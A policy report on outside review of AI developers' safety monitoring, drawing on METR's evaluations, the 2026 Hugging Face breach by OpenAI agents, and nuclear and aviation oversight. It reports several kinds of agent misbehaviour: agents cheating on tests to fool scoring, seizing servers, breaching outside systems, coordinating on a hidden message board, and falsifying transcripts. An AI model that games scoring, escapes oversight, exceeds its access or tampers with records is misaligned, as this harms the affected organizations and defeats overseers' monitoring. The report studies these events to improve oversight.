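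METR argues that assessing a whole company at regular intervals works better than assessing each model at its public release. A review at release comes too late for a model that employees and agents have been using internally for months.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

METR also evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release, but that evaluation tested the model, not OpenAI's internal systems. It examined those systems most closely after the attack on Hugging Face, when METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating what the agents had done. Charnock and colleagues report that the investigators could not question the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. The investigators had so much material that they had to use AI agents for much of the analysis, and these agents were often unreliable.

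Google took part in the Frontier Risk Report, but METR did its hands-on test of monitoring at Anthropic. In its safety framework, Google DeepMind promises external evaluations "as appropriate", so the company decides when it needs one.

The table separates reviews that tested monitoring from those that did not.

| Review | What the reviewers worked with | Did they test live monitoring? |
|---|---|---|
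| METR on Anthropic's 2025 pilot report | Unredacted report, internal critique, sample test data | No |
| METR on sabotage by Opus 4.6 | Unredacted report, internal critique, written answers | No, but they recommended wider coverage |
| METR on automated research | Survey questions, summaries of follow-ups, other internal evidence | No |
| METR's three-week pilot at Anthropic | Internal monitoring systems | Yes, some of them |
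| Frontier Risk Report | Internal models at four companies, nonpublic information | Only through the pilot at Anthropic |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI | Evidence from one incident | No, they reconstructed the agents' behavior |
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol | The model | No |
| MCNAIR on Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic's case on weapons risk | No |

### Scores for written promises

Companies also differ in how much outside review they promise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) compares the frameworks of twelve developers with risk management practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It scores each framework on 65 weighted criteria and supports each of the 780 scores with quotations and reasons.

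Anthropic had the highest overall score, at 34 percent, and Cohere the lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. A company that adopted its rivals' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so most developers could improve considerably by using methods that already exist. All twelve scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would tolerate, which leaves reviewers without a clear limit for judging adequacy.

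The Abu Dhabi company G42 scored 90 percent on external audits, Anthropic 75, OpenAI 50 and xAI 10. These scores measure written commitments, so a developer would keep its marks if it promised an audit and never held one, and would gain nothing by letting METR audit it if its framework didn't mention audits. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that documents may not reflect practice, that they scored whether commitments were present rather than how good they were, and that scoring involves judgment.

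They also found that Anthropic limits its promised compliance review to procedure. Under the July 2026 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its safety framework, a third party will still check about once a year whether the company followed the policy's main procedural commitments, "not substantive outcomes". The reviewer could confirm that Anthropic had published a risk report on time and sent it to the board, but would not have to assess whether monitoring 10 percent of Claude Code use was enough.

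Anthropic's policy provides for a more demanding review of its risk reports. Reviewers would see almost everything, judge the evidence, reasoning and redactions, and aim to publish within 30 days. They could not have a financial interest in Anthropic and could publish any criticism that did not reveal confidential information, which is a stronger position than METR had in the spring.

But unless the Trust requests it, Anthropic has to hold this review only when a report covers a "highly capable" model and is so heavily redacted that readers cannot judge its conclusions. A model is highly capable if Anthropic decides that it has crossed the policy's threshold for automated AI research. The company revised that threshold in July. Under the new wording, a model does not cross it if AI progress is holding steady or slowing, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI tools.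 Anthropic said it wanted to capture the start of rapid self-improvement, which had proved hard to define. The change, which no legislature had to approve, also affects when the company must let a reviewer in.

### The pledges of September 2026

In September, after the summer's incidents, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators on an ongoing basis, whether or not its rivals did the same. Sam Altman of OpenAI then promised outside evaluators the same sort of access that employees have. Charnock and colleagues report that Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support, which falls short of a commitment. The AI Evaluator Forum also endorsed the idea and set out minimum conditions for such assessments to be credible.

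The White House preferred to let the industry police itself. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports a White House official's complaint that the leading companies had not agreed on what they wanted. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord under which each company would have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Auditing internal controls would probably be closer to the Illinois audit than to METR's three weeks of attacking monitors, although a company could ask for both.

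OpenAI had started to carry out its pledge by November, when it admitted its first four embedded assessors. Their access to staff and messages is limited, but their work on OpenAI's monitoring systems should produce evidence that METR's six-day investigation could not. Anthropic's pledge is broader on paper than its three-week pilot with METR because it is for an ongoing arrangement.

### What willing companies can show

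These reviews are evidence that outsiders can examine a developer's safety evidence without exposing its secrets. METR read unredacted reports and internal critiques, and across two published reviews it had to rephrase only one minor point to protect Anthropic's confidential information. The reviews also show that a small team can find important problems quickly. One researcher found holes in Anthropic's monitoring within three weeks, and METR identified the miscounted survey answer without needing access to the model's code.

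The voluntary reviews are weaker evidence that reviewers could cover a whole company every year. METR needed nine weeks for one section of one report, and Anthropic plans to publish a new report every three to six months. The pilot tested some of one company's monitors once. None of these reviews did the full job of recomputing a developer's coverage figure from raw logs, planting test cases across its systems and following the alerts to a decision.

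The average result from voluntary reviews could also make the industry look safer than it is, because a developer that knows its monitoring is poor has more reason to refuse a review. Henry Papadatos, who runs the research group SaferAI and worked on the framework study, told Curi that public disclosures by AI companies are good but depend on goodwill, which he does not think is enough.

An unwilling company could also comply badly, for example by answering slowly or coaching employees before interviews, and reviewers who rely on its good faith would probably not notice. An auditor with a statutory right to OpenAI's infrastructure data could have insisted on the direct access that METR and Redwood lacked, and reported OpenAI to the regulator if it refused.

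## What measurement tests and the 2026 incidents show

An auditor entitled to see every record can still report a number that means very little. In June 2026, METR's measurement of an OpenAI model was either 11 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how the testers scored cheating. Anthropic's index of the share of its research led by AI rose from under 1 percent to 26 percent in six months, but Anthropic's own models did the rating. The year's incidents mostly involve a different weakness. OpenAI's monitoring tools raised two alarms in the two weeks before its agents attacked Hugging Face, and staff investigated both, but the tests continued.

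### One model, three scores

METR often describes a model's ability by its 50 percent time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. The model cheated by exploiting faults in the test or breaking the rules of the task. METR (2026) detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup, so it calculated the horizon in three ways.

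| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at tasks of a certain length, solving 40 honestly, failing 30 and cheating on 30. Its success rate is 40 percent if cheating counts as failure, as it does under METR's usual rule. The rate is 57 percent if testers discard the attempts with cheating, and 70 percent if cheating counts as success. Only the first rate is below half, so tasks of that length are beyond the model's horizon under the usual rule but within it under the other two. Discarding attempts also left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which helps explain why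 the interval extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

METR's usual rule of giving no credit for tasks a model cheated on is reasonable, since a model that cheats has not solved the task. But the rule can make a badly behaved model look less capable than it is, because the model could have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Transformer notes that 11.3 hours is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. A dashboard showing only that comparison could suggest that GPT-5.6 Sol needed weaker safeguards than Mythos, although METR does not consider any of the three figures robust.

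A reviewer with the transcripts could ask people to re-judge a sample of the attempts labeled as cheating, without telling them how each label affects the score. The reviewer could also check whether the testers chose their rule before they saw the results. Repeating some tasks with different instructions would also help, because METR believes their wording can affect how often a model cheats.

eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that the model's score of 11.3 hours refers to how long tasks take humans, and that the model fails half of the tasks of that length. A legislator who saw only the figure might think that the model can work unsupervised for 11.3 hours. Writing a threshold into law without a scoring rule would be a worse mistake. If a law required extra safeguards above 40 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would be exempt under the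 scoring rule that gives 11.3 hours but covered under the one that gives 71.

METR still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, but based this on the long-term trend and on other test results that OpenAI had shared. OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion that depended on non-public information. OpenAI did not change METR's conclusions, but METR warned the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

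In a 26 June publication, METR also took some comfort from OpenAI's internal monitoring, which had caught the model misbehaving. On the same day, according to OpenAI's later technical report, agents in the company's research environment gained administrator control of an internal server. Models may behave differently in tests than in ordinary use, and may escape monitoring altogether. METR had cautioned that a pre-release evaluation cannot determine whether models are learning to evade monitoring, because answering that question requires deep access to internal systems.

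### How much research Claude leads

In September Anthropic published a prototype of its R&D Automation Index. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI, running from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

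Anthropic based the index on internal work records, including Slack messages, and used its own models to rate them. The boundary between AL3 and AL4 is a matter of judgment, so a small bias could change the result considerably. If 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or AL4, and the models mistakenly rated one in ten AL3 tasks as AL4, the true AL4 share would be about 19 percent instead of 26. The same bias in February would have pushed that month's figure well above 1 percent, unless Claude was doing very little AL3 work then. The rise is therefore probably real, but its size is uncertain.

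Reviewers could ask human researchers to rate a random sample of tasks from both months without seeing the models' ratings. They could also check that the same model, with the same instructions, rated both months. They would need to know what the percentage measures, since a quarter of all tasks, working hours or the research budget would be very different amounts. Staff may also keep fuller records of the work they give to Claude than of other work, which would inflate its share. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the company plans to give embedded evaluators access to internal systems and data comparable to what its employees have. That access should be enough for all these checks.

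A legislator could easily misread the headline to mean that a quarter of Anthropic's research happens without people, that research has become 26 percent faster, or that the company is a quarter of the way to full automation, none of which the index measures. But the absence of AL5 work isn't very reassuring. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* criticizes Anthropic's earlier risk report for overlooking how much AI could speed up research before automating it completely.

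### Anthropic's monitoring figures

Anthropic also disclosed the kind of figures a safety dashboard would show. According to Mint, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time in August on the company's most-used internal platform, and a monitor checked every action before the agent carried it out. The monitor analyzed more than a billion decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 21,000. A separate system reads transcripts afterward and flags about 100,000 a week for further automated review. About 50 of those reach a person.

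As Mint describes it, the "100 percent" covers the agents on one platform, though most legislators would probably take it to mean that Anthropic watches all its agents. The low rate of blocks could mean that the agents behave well, as most legislators would probably assume, or that the monitor misses a lot. A reviewer could ask which agents run elsewhere, plant test cases, and read a sample of the roughly 99,950 flagged transcripts a week that no person sees.

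Press reports differ on what another figure measures. Mint reports that about 6 percent of Anthropic's computing power for AI research went to safety work in one sample week in July, and that the share was about 12 percent for AI-driven research. Ghaffary describes the same 6 to 12 percent as going toward safety monitoring. Safety work could include much research unrelated to monitoring agents, so a committee that relied on Ghaffary's description might greatly overestimate how much computing power Anthropic devotes to monitoring. A reviewer should obtain the company's definition of the figure and the figures for other weeks.

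### The warnings before the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs before its agents attacked Hugging Face, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report.

| Date in 2026 | Stage | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Early event | Agents leave each other messages on an internal server and later reach the internet through it |
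| About 26 May | Detection | An internal team sees some of the messages and the forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | Detection and decision | An alert leads staff to the message board. On-call staff advise that the test does not have to stop |
| 5–7 July | Detection and decision | Agent traffic has crashed the server, and another alert goes off. Staff find that agents had taken control of it, rebuild it with tighter access, and resume hacking tests |
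| 11–13 July | Main event | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Public disclosure | Hugging Face announces a breach |
| 19 July | Detection and decision | An alert about activity on OpenAI's own systems leads staff to stop the tests |
| 20 July | Outside notice | OpenAI connects its agents to the breach and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | Public disclosure | OpenAI announces its role |

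OpenAI's report describes no alert during the attack on Hugging Face. The 19 July alert came about eight days after that attack began and concerned a separate break-in on OpenAI's own systems. While investigating the break-in, OpenAI staff found stolen Hugging Face credentials and contacted Hugging Face, whose answers confirmed the connection. The California complaint instead says OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face. If OpenAI's account is correct, its monitoring did lead it to the attack, but only after the damage was done. A reviewer could settle which account is correct by comparing the alert logs with the messages between the two companies.

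The earlier alerts matter more for designing a dashboard. If OpenAI had tracked the share of alerts that a person investigated, the alerts of 27 June and 5 July would both have counted as successes, even though the weakness was in what staff concluded and whom they told. OpenAI acknowledges that, in early July, the leaders in charge of incident detection and response did not know about the message board or understand its significance, although a team had seen signs of it in May. It also accepts, with hindsight, that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

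On 19 July, staff stopped the tests about five and a half hours after the alert. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security tools. Most of the delay came before anyone gave a stop order, so Control Room, which OpenAI has since built, would have shortened it very little. OpenAI's new rules address the delay before a stop order. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor finds something worrying, and expects them to pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A reviewer could time both steps. The pause rule would probably have required staff to pause the test on 27 June, because they had confirmed that the alert was genuine.

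OpenAI claims that its current monitoring, which reads models' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. A reviewer could test this by running the monitor on the July logs. But OpenAI has studied this attack closely, so catching it would not prove that the monitor could catch an unfamiliar one. The test should include incidents that the monitor's developers have not seen. An alert also does not guarantee a decision to stop, as the events of June showed.

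Before the attack, OpenAI had focused this type of monitoring on agents that write code for its staff rather than on research tests. A company-wide average could have hidden that gap, especially if coding agents made up most of the activity. An overall rate can also hide changes in severity. OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs behind the model mainly responsible for the attack. It found that the overall rate of unauthorized communication between agents had stayed roughly constant, while the rate of the more serious kind had risen sharply.

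### What the outside investigators could examine

Platformer notes that no rule required OpenAI to make so much detail public. The company also invited two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research to investigate. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), came out on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

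The two reports differ on the agents' motive. OpenAI describes agents trying to find the solutions to their test online, and Fortune (2026) had given a similar explanation in July. METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored so that they could fool the scoring system. The difference matters to a company deciding how to prevent another attack, because hiding the answers would not deter agents that want to fool the scoring system. If a committee had asked for an explanation in July, it might have received the wrong one.

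The investigation also shows why a reviewer should check whether the records a company selects are complete. OpenAI first provided about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators raised concerns about completeness, and on their third visit they received 1,196 transcripts from a broader search. To check whether these were enough, they picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. They concluded that the agents in their data wrote well over 95 percent of the relevant messages. A statutory reviewer could use the same method to test a company's logs.

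Even complete transcripts would not have been fully reliable. Agents had falsified parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts the investigators examined. All the cases they found were small experiments, but they could not rule out better-hidden cases. They also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol for much of their analysis, although agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. METR did not notice the model lying but could not be confident that it would have detected a lie. A standing reviewer should keep a second record that the agents cannot alter and use a different developer's model to read the transcripts.

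OpenAI limited the investigation to seven questions about events between 26 June and 13 July. Nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. The investigation did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation or its planned fixes. The investigators therefore did not independently examine the May warnings or the break-in of 19 July, and the account of how staff handled the earlier alerts relies mostly on OpenAI's own statements.

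OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. METR says that, apart from redactions noted in the text, nothing important to its conclusions was missing. It stands by those conclusions, but admits that its worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some of its drafting and editing decisions. A legal duty to admit investigators would remove much of that pressure and let a regulator decide which questions the investigators ask.

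### Incidents found weeks or months later

OpenAI took much longer to learn of another incident. In June its agents accessed a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August, at least 32 days later, and reported it to Australia in September. A 72-hour reporting deadline that began when the company found out would have made little difference to how long the access went unnoticed. It could have shortened the wait between August and September if the law covered the incident and required notice to the affected country.

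For an incident like this, a reviewer would want to know from the log when the agent first contacted the portal and when any monitoring tool first flagged it. If a tool raised an alert in June, staff failed to act on it, but if none did, either the tools weren't monitoring that activity (coverage) or they were and missed the incident (recall). A legislator told only that OpenAI reported the incident in September would not know which of these failures occurred, or that the incident took place in June.

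Anthropic's delay was longer still, at about three months. Its models had breached three outside organizations during misconfigured evaluations, starting in April. The company searched its old transcripts, which evidently held the evidence all along, only after OpenAI's announcement on 21 July. It disclosed the breaches on 30 July, so finding and announcing them took at most nine days.

On a dashboard, the share of sessions logged is a very different metric from the share checked for unauthorized access by a person or an automated system. Anthropic could have had a perfect score on the first while the breaches went unnoticed. Its July review also depended on OpenAI, a competitor, disclosing its own bad news, and nobody knows when Anthropic would have searched otherwise.

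### What a standing review might have changed

Whether a standing reviewer would have prevented any of these incidents is speculative. The reviewer would probably have had the best chance at Anthropic. Regularly sampling test transcripts and checking them for connections to outside systems might have revealed the April breach within weeks, and the company could then have corrected its test settings before the later breaches. But a random sample could easily have missed a handful of bad runs among many thousands, so the reviewer would have needed to search all the transcripts for such connections.

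An annual audit of OpenAI in early 2026 could not have found the message board, because agents did not start it until May. It might have found that OpenAI was not monitoring the reasoning of agents in research tests. A compliance audit might not have reported this gap if OpenAI had never promised to monitor those tests, but an adequacy assessment should have.

An embedded evaluator might have heard about the message board in late May and made sure senior staff knew, and might have objected when the test continued on 27 June. But OpenAI's responders knew about the message board by then and still judged that the test could continue. An outsider with the same information could have agreed. A reviewer's advice would have helped more if the company had already set a rule for when to stop.

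A reviewer might also have questioned the hacking test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, about 22 percent, but these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. METR understands that OpenAI's scoring did not check how an agent had obtained its answer, so some forms of cheating could have counted as success. Removing tasks that were probably impossible would have given agents less reason to cheat and made the score more accurate.

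METR wants companies to track such incidents systematically, with independent researchers leading or reviewing investigations of the worst ones. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases in which large developers' agents faked results, escaped their test environments or did things their users did not want. A standing reviewer could keep a similar list inside each company and include near misses, such as the internet access in May and the server takeover in June. Neither had harmed Hugging Face, but together they might have led OpenAI to delay restarting the tests on 7 July.

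## What nuclear and aviation safety reviews show

Outsiders already check companies' own safety figures in nuclear power and aviation. Since 2000, American nuclear plants have sent safety indicators every quarter to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), whose inspectors verify them. In 2020, after two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people, Congress ordered an expert panel to review how the company manages safety. Both arrangements give outsiders access to closely guarded information, but they also show that safety indicators can miss a lot. At the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, acid ate a hole in the reactor's steel lid, and no indicator measured such damage. Boeing had a safety dashboard, but few employees understood what it tracked.

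### How the NRC grades reactors

The NRC's Reactor Oversight Process combines 17 indicators with inspectors' findings in seven areas of safety, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Power Safety Report Cards*. Each indicator and finding gets a color. For findings, the NRC says green means very low safety significance, white low to moderate, yellow substantial and red high.

The colors determine which of five columns a reactor occupies in a chart called the action matrix. Beyond Nuclear's *Reactor Performance* (2024) explains that reactors in column 1 get only the baseline inspections, those in columns 2 and 3 get extra scrutiny from a regional office, and those in columns 4 and 5 get attention from headquarters. A plant in column 5 is not allowed to operate. Under the previous system, the NRC graded reactors only about once every two years, and a low grade led to little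 more than observation. The Dresden plant in Illinois spent nearly eight of that system's last ten years on a watch list, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reactor Oversight Process*.

Reporting the indicators is technically voluntary. The federal paperwork for the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Regulatory Assessment Performance Indicator Guideline* (2013), the industry manual for calculating them, is titled "Voluntary Reporting of Performance Indicators". But a plant that submits false figures breaks NRC rules. The indicators help the NRC decide where to inspect, and it can inspect a plant whether or not the plant reports them. The agency also bases its own inspectors at each plant, where they can read logs and watch the control room on any working day.

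### One indicator, from count to response

A scram is a rapid shutdown of a reactor. Frequent unplanned scrams suggest that equipment is failing or that staff are making mistakes, so the NRC tracks how often they happen:

> Unplanned scrams per 7,000 critical hours = 7,000 × unplanned scrams in the past four quarters ÷ critical hours in the past four quarters

A reactor is critical when it sustains a nuclear chain reaction. A period of 7,000 hours is about 80 percent of a year. The indicator turns white above 3, yellow above 6 and red above 25. The table applies those thresholds to a reactor that was critical for 8,000 hours and gives the NRC's description of what each band means.

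| Unplanned scrams in a year | Indicator | Color | Meaning for oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 0 to 2.6 | Green | No additional oversight |
| 4 to 6 | 3.5 to 5.3 | White | The NRC may increase oversight |
| 7 to 28 | 6.1 to 24.5 | Yellow | The NRC takes specific actions |
| 29 or more | 25.4 or more | Red | Unacceptable loss of safety margin |

The rate depends on how long the reactor ran. Three scrams in 8,000 hours give a green result, but three in 5,000 hours give a rate of 4.2, which is white.

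Even this simple count leads to arguments. The utility PSEG wanted to exclude a scram because a dropped control rod had already stopped the chain reaction before operators shut the reactor down. The NRC's *Archived FAQs* (2007), a 170-page public collection of such questions, sets out PSEG's argument. AI companies face the same problem when they decide whether an attack by hundreds of agents is one incident or hundreds. A public archive of rulings would stop each company from settling the question privately in its own favor.

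The indicator counts manual scrams (emergency shutdowns) as well as automatic ones, which could make an operator hesitate to shut down a reactor when in doubt. An AI law that penalized companies for each emergency stop could also discourage staff from stopping an AI agent that is behaving suspiciously. Legislators should instead count the events that made a stop necessary.

The NRC also left some indicators without a yellow or red threshold because it could not tie those indicators directly to data on risk.

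### The hole at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at Davis-Besse found a cavity in the lid of the reactor vessel. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through a cracked nozzle and eaten through about six inches of steel, leaving only a thin stainless-steel lining to contain the reactor's pressure. If the lining had burst, cooling water would have poured out of the vessel.

None of the plant's indicators measured the condition of the lid. The closest one tracked cooling water leaks whose source the plant had identified, and it turned white only when leakage reached half the limit in the plant's license. The nozzle leak was small and nobody had traced it, so this indicator almost certainly stayed green. The NRC had been using the new system for less than two years, but a longer record of the same figures would not have revealed the hole.

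The indicators missed some warning signs. Rust and boric acid repeatedly clogged the filters of the plant's radiation monitors, and workers had seen rust-colored deposits on the lid in 2000. But the industry had concluded in 1993, with the NRC's agreement, that a plant would notice such a leak before it seriously damaged the lid (according to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation*), and nobody at Davis-Besse tested that assumption in time.

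An NRC task force concluded that the event was preventable. According to the NRC's *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, the task force found that the NRC, the owner and the industry had failed to follow up on relevant experience at other reactors, and that the owner had not given safety problems enough attention. The NRC had also failed to use information it already had when it assessed the plant. OpenAI made a similar mistake in 2026 with the early signs of its agents' message board.

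The NRC had also relied on what the owner, FirstEnergy, told it. The agency wanted the plant to check its nozzles by the end of 2001, but FirstEnergy persuaded it to wait until February 2002, partly by giving it inaccurate accounts of earlier inspections. In 2006 the company agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution for false statements. A reviewer who interviews an AI developer's managers but doesn't read its logs could be misled in the same way.

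The NRC gave the plant a red finding. Nuclear Engineering International reports that a special oversight panel listed the steps FirstEnergy had to take to show that its safety systems and management had improved. The plant stayed shut for about two years. The task force made 51 recommendations to the NRC in September 2002, and senior managers endorsed all but two, according to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*. In 2003 the agency ordered similar plants to inspect their reactor lids more thoroughly, which addressed the danger more directly than a new indicator would have.

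The NRC says that after the restart it supplemented its own staff's oversight by reviewing 20 assessments of the plant by independent organizations, and that by 2009 it was satisfied FirstEnergy had fixed its organizational problems. By then this one plant had received close attention for seven years, during which its design hardly changed.

### The panel that reviewed Boeing

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some manufacturers approve parts of their own work. At Boeing, more than 1,000 people inspect aircraft, approve designs and witness tests on the FAA's behalf. They are supposed to act independently of Boeing, although it influences their pay and careers. After the 737 MAX crashes, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020, which required a panel to review companies that held this authority for large passenger and cargo aircraft.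 In practice, the panel reviewed only Boeing.

U.S. Congress' *Expert Review of Organization Designation Authorizations for Transport Airplanes* specified the panel's 24 members.

| Members | Number |
|---|---|
| FAA employees | 5 |
| NASA representatives | 2 |
| Union representatives, for pilots, aircraft workers and FAA staff | 6 |
| Airline employees who help run safety management systems | 4 |
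| Representatives of other companies with delegated authority | 4 |
| Independent engineering experts | 2 |
| Lawyer with no recent ties to the company under review | 1 |

The panel could vote by majority to enter Boeing's premises, interview employees and inspect any unredacted records directly necessary for its work. If Boeing and the panel disagreed about whether information was confidential, an FAA employee who was not a political appointee would decide. The Illinois AI law does not explicitly give auditors a right to conduct interviews, and it lets the developer decide what to redact.

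The panel could report a finding if 10 members endorsed it, but a recommendation needed 18. Seven members could therefore block a proposed remedy but not keep the problem out of the report. An AI panel that included developers' employees would benefit from the same rule.

According to FAA's *Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review Report*, panel members read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, analyzed seven surveys by the company and two unions, and interviewed more than 250 Boeing and FAA employees in sessions of at least an hour. Members had to sign confidentiality agreements with both the FAA and Boeing, which prevented them from using assistants to help with the documents. Some interviewees mentioned that Boeing's legal department had briefed them beforehand, so they may have told the panel less than they otherwise would have.

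The FAA published the report on 26 February 2024, with 27 findings and 53 recommendations. The panel found a disconnect between senior managers and other employees on safety. Many employees did not understand Boeing's safety management system, and some doubted that its anonymous reporting channel was really anonymous. Boeing's reorganization of the staff who act for the FAA had reduced the opportunities to retaliate against them, but managers could still do so through decisions about pay and furloughs.

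### What the panel learned about Boeing's dashboard

Boeing's dashboard tracked safety goals, compliance with regulations and whether aircraft matched their approved designs. The panel found that employees and some managers knew little about the dashboard's measures or their purpose. The panel itself could not distinguish the new measures from the company's older tracking methods. It recommended that Boeing test whether its indicators worked and adapt them to the work employees do at each site.

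Other figures measured effort instead of results. Boeing counted how many employees had completed safety training but not how much they had learned. Product safety accounted for only about 4 percent of executives' annual bonus award for 2022. When the panel asked for figures showing whether Boeing's changes to its delegated work had succeeded, the company supplied none, and the panel concluded that Boeing was not actively checking. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to draw this kind of adverse inference.

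The interviews revealed problems that the documents did not. Javier de Luis, a panel member and aerospace engineer whose sister died in one of the crashes, described them in the hearing record *FAA Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) Expert Panel Report* (Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, 2025). He said that when panel members asked employees what safety metric they were working toward, the employees could talk about production metrics but not safety ones. Someone reviewing an AI developer could ask the same question of the people who handle monitoring alerts.

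However, the panel's report describes no attempt to recompute Boeing's figures from the underlying records, and De Luis acknowledged that the panel could not conduct a statistically significant review. The panel's method was good at finding out whether employees understood and trusted the safety system, but it probably would not have caught a miscounted indicator. A review of an AI developer's dashboard would need the sampling and planted test cases described earlier, as well as interviews.

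### What followed, and when

The law helped legislators follow up. The panel had to send its report to Congress and the FAA at the same time, and the FAA had to publish it within five days. The FAA then had six months to explain to Congress why it rejected any recommendations, and a year to report on the ones it accepted. Senators questioned three panel members in April 2024, seven weeks after publication. The FRONTIER Act would not send reviewers' assessments to Congress.

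Boeing was supposed to have six months to write a plan for carrying out the recommendations. The FAA cut this to 90 days after a panel blew off a Boeing aircraft in flight in January 2024. Boeing's plan, submitted that May, included six production measures for the FAA to watch. The agency had also capped 737 production at 38 aircraft a month, and did not raise the cap until October 2025. In its *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024), the FAA agreed with all 53 recommendations and promised to track their completion. But completing a recommendation does not prove that it made aircraft safer. The FAA would need to check, for instance, whether employees had begun to trust the reporting channel.

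Congress wanted the panel to convene within 30 days of the law's passage in December 2020, but *U.S. FAA names experts to review Boeing safety culture after fatal crashes* reports that the FAA missed the deadline for appointing it. Members first met in March 2023 and finished three months after their own deadline. The report came out 38 months after the law passed, when Boeing was still making essentially the same aircraft. But an AI panel that Congress ordered in March 2027 would, on the same timetable, report in May 2030, probably on models that developers had long since replaced.

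### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Nuclear indicators change slowly enough for people to learn what they mean. The NRC's *Performance Indicator Guidance* still refers plants to the August 2013 edition of the manual. When the agency considered changing two scram indicators, it piloted the proposals for six months (NRC, 2002). Anthropic's index of AI-led research rose from almost nothing to about a quarter in the same length of time. If a regulator tested an AI metric for six months, developers might change how they use their agents before the test ended.

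The NRC also has decades of records from dozens of reactors, so it can tell when a plant's scram rate is unusual. An AI regulator would have short records from a handful of developers. It could notice that a company's share of unmonitored sessions had doubled and ask why, but it would have little basis for deciding that 5 percent unmonitored is tolerable and 10 percent is dangerous. It should follow the NRC and leave a threshold blank when no data support it, or openly describe it as a precaution. Long records do not remove the problem. The NRC knew of only two earlier cases of corrosion like that at Davis-Besse, both from 1987, and did not expect the hole found there.

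A reactor's operating hours are easy to verify because a running plant normally sends electricity to the grid. People outside an AI company cannot see how many agent sessions it runs, so a reviewer would need the compute accounting described earlier.

Unlike reactors, AI agents can also tamper with the evidence, and some did in the transcripts from the attack on Hugging Face. An AI reviewer therefore has to consider possible false accounts from both the company and its models, while nuclear inspectors only have to consider whether the people running the reactor have falsified records, as happened in FirstEnergy's case.

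### What legislators could borrow

The most useful part of the nuclear system is probably that the regulator sets its response to a bad result in advance, which it can do without knowing the risk precisely. A law could require a reviewer to inspect within two weeks if a developer's monitoring coverage fell below the level it had promised, and require the regulator to restrict the affected agents if coverage had not recovered after a month. The company would know the consequences beforehand, and officials could not simply watch a poor performer for eight years, as the NRC did with Dresden.

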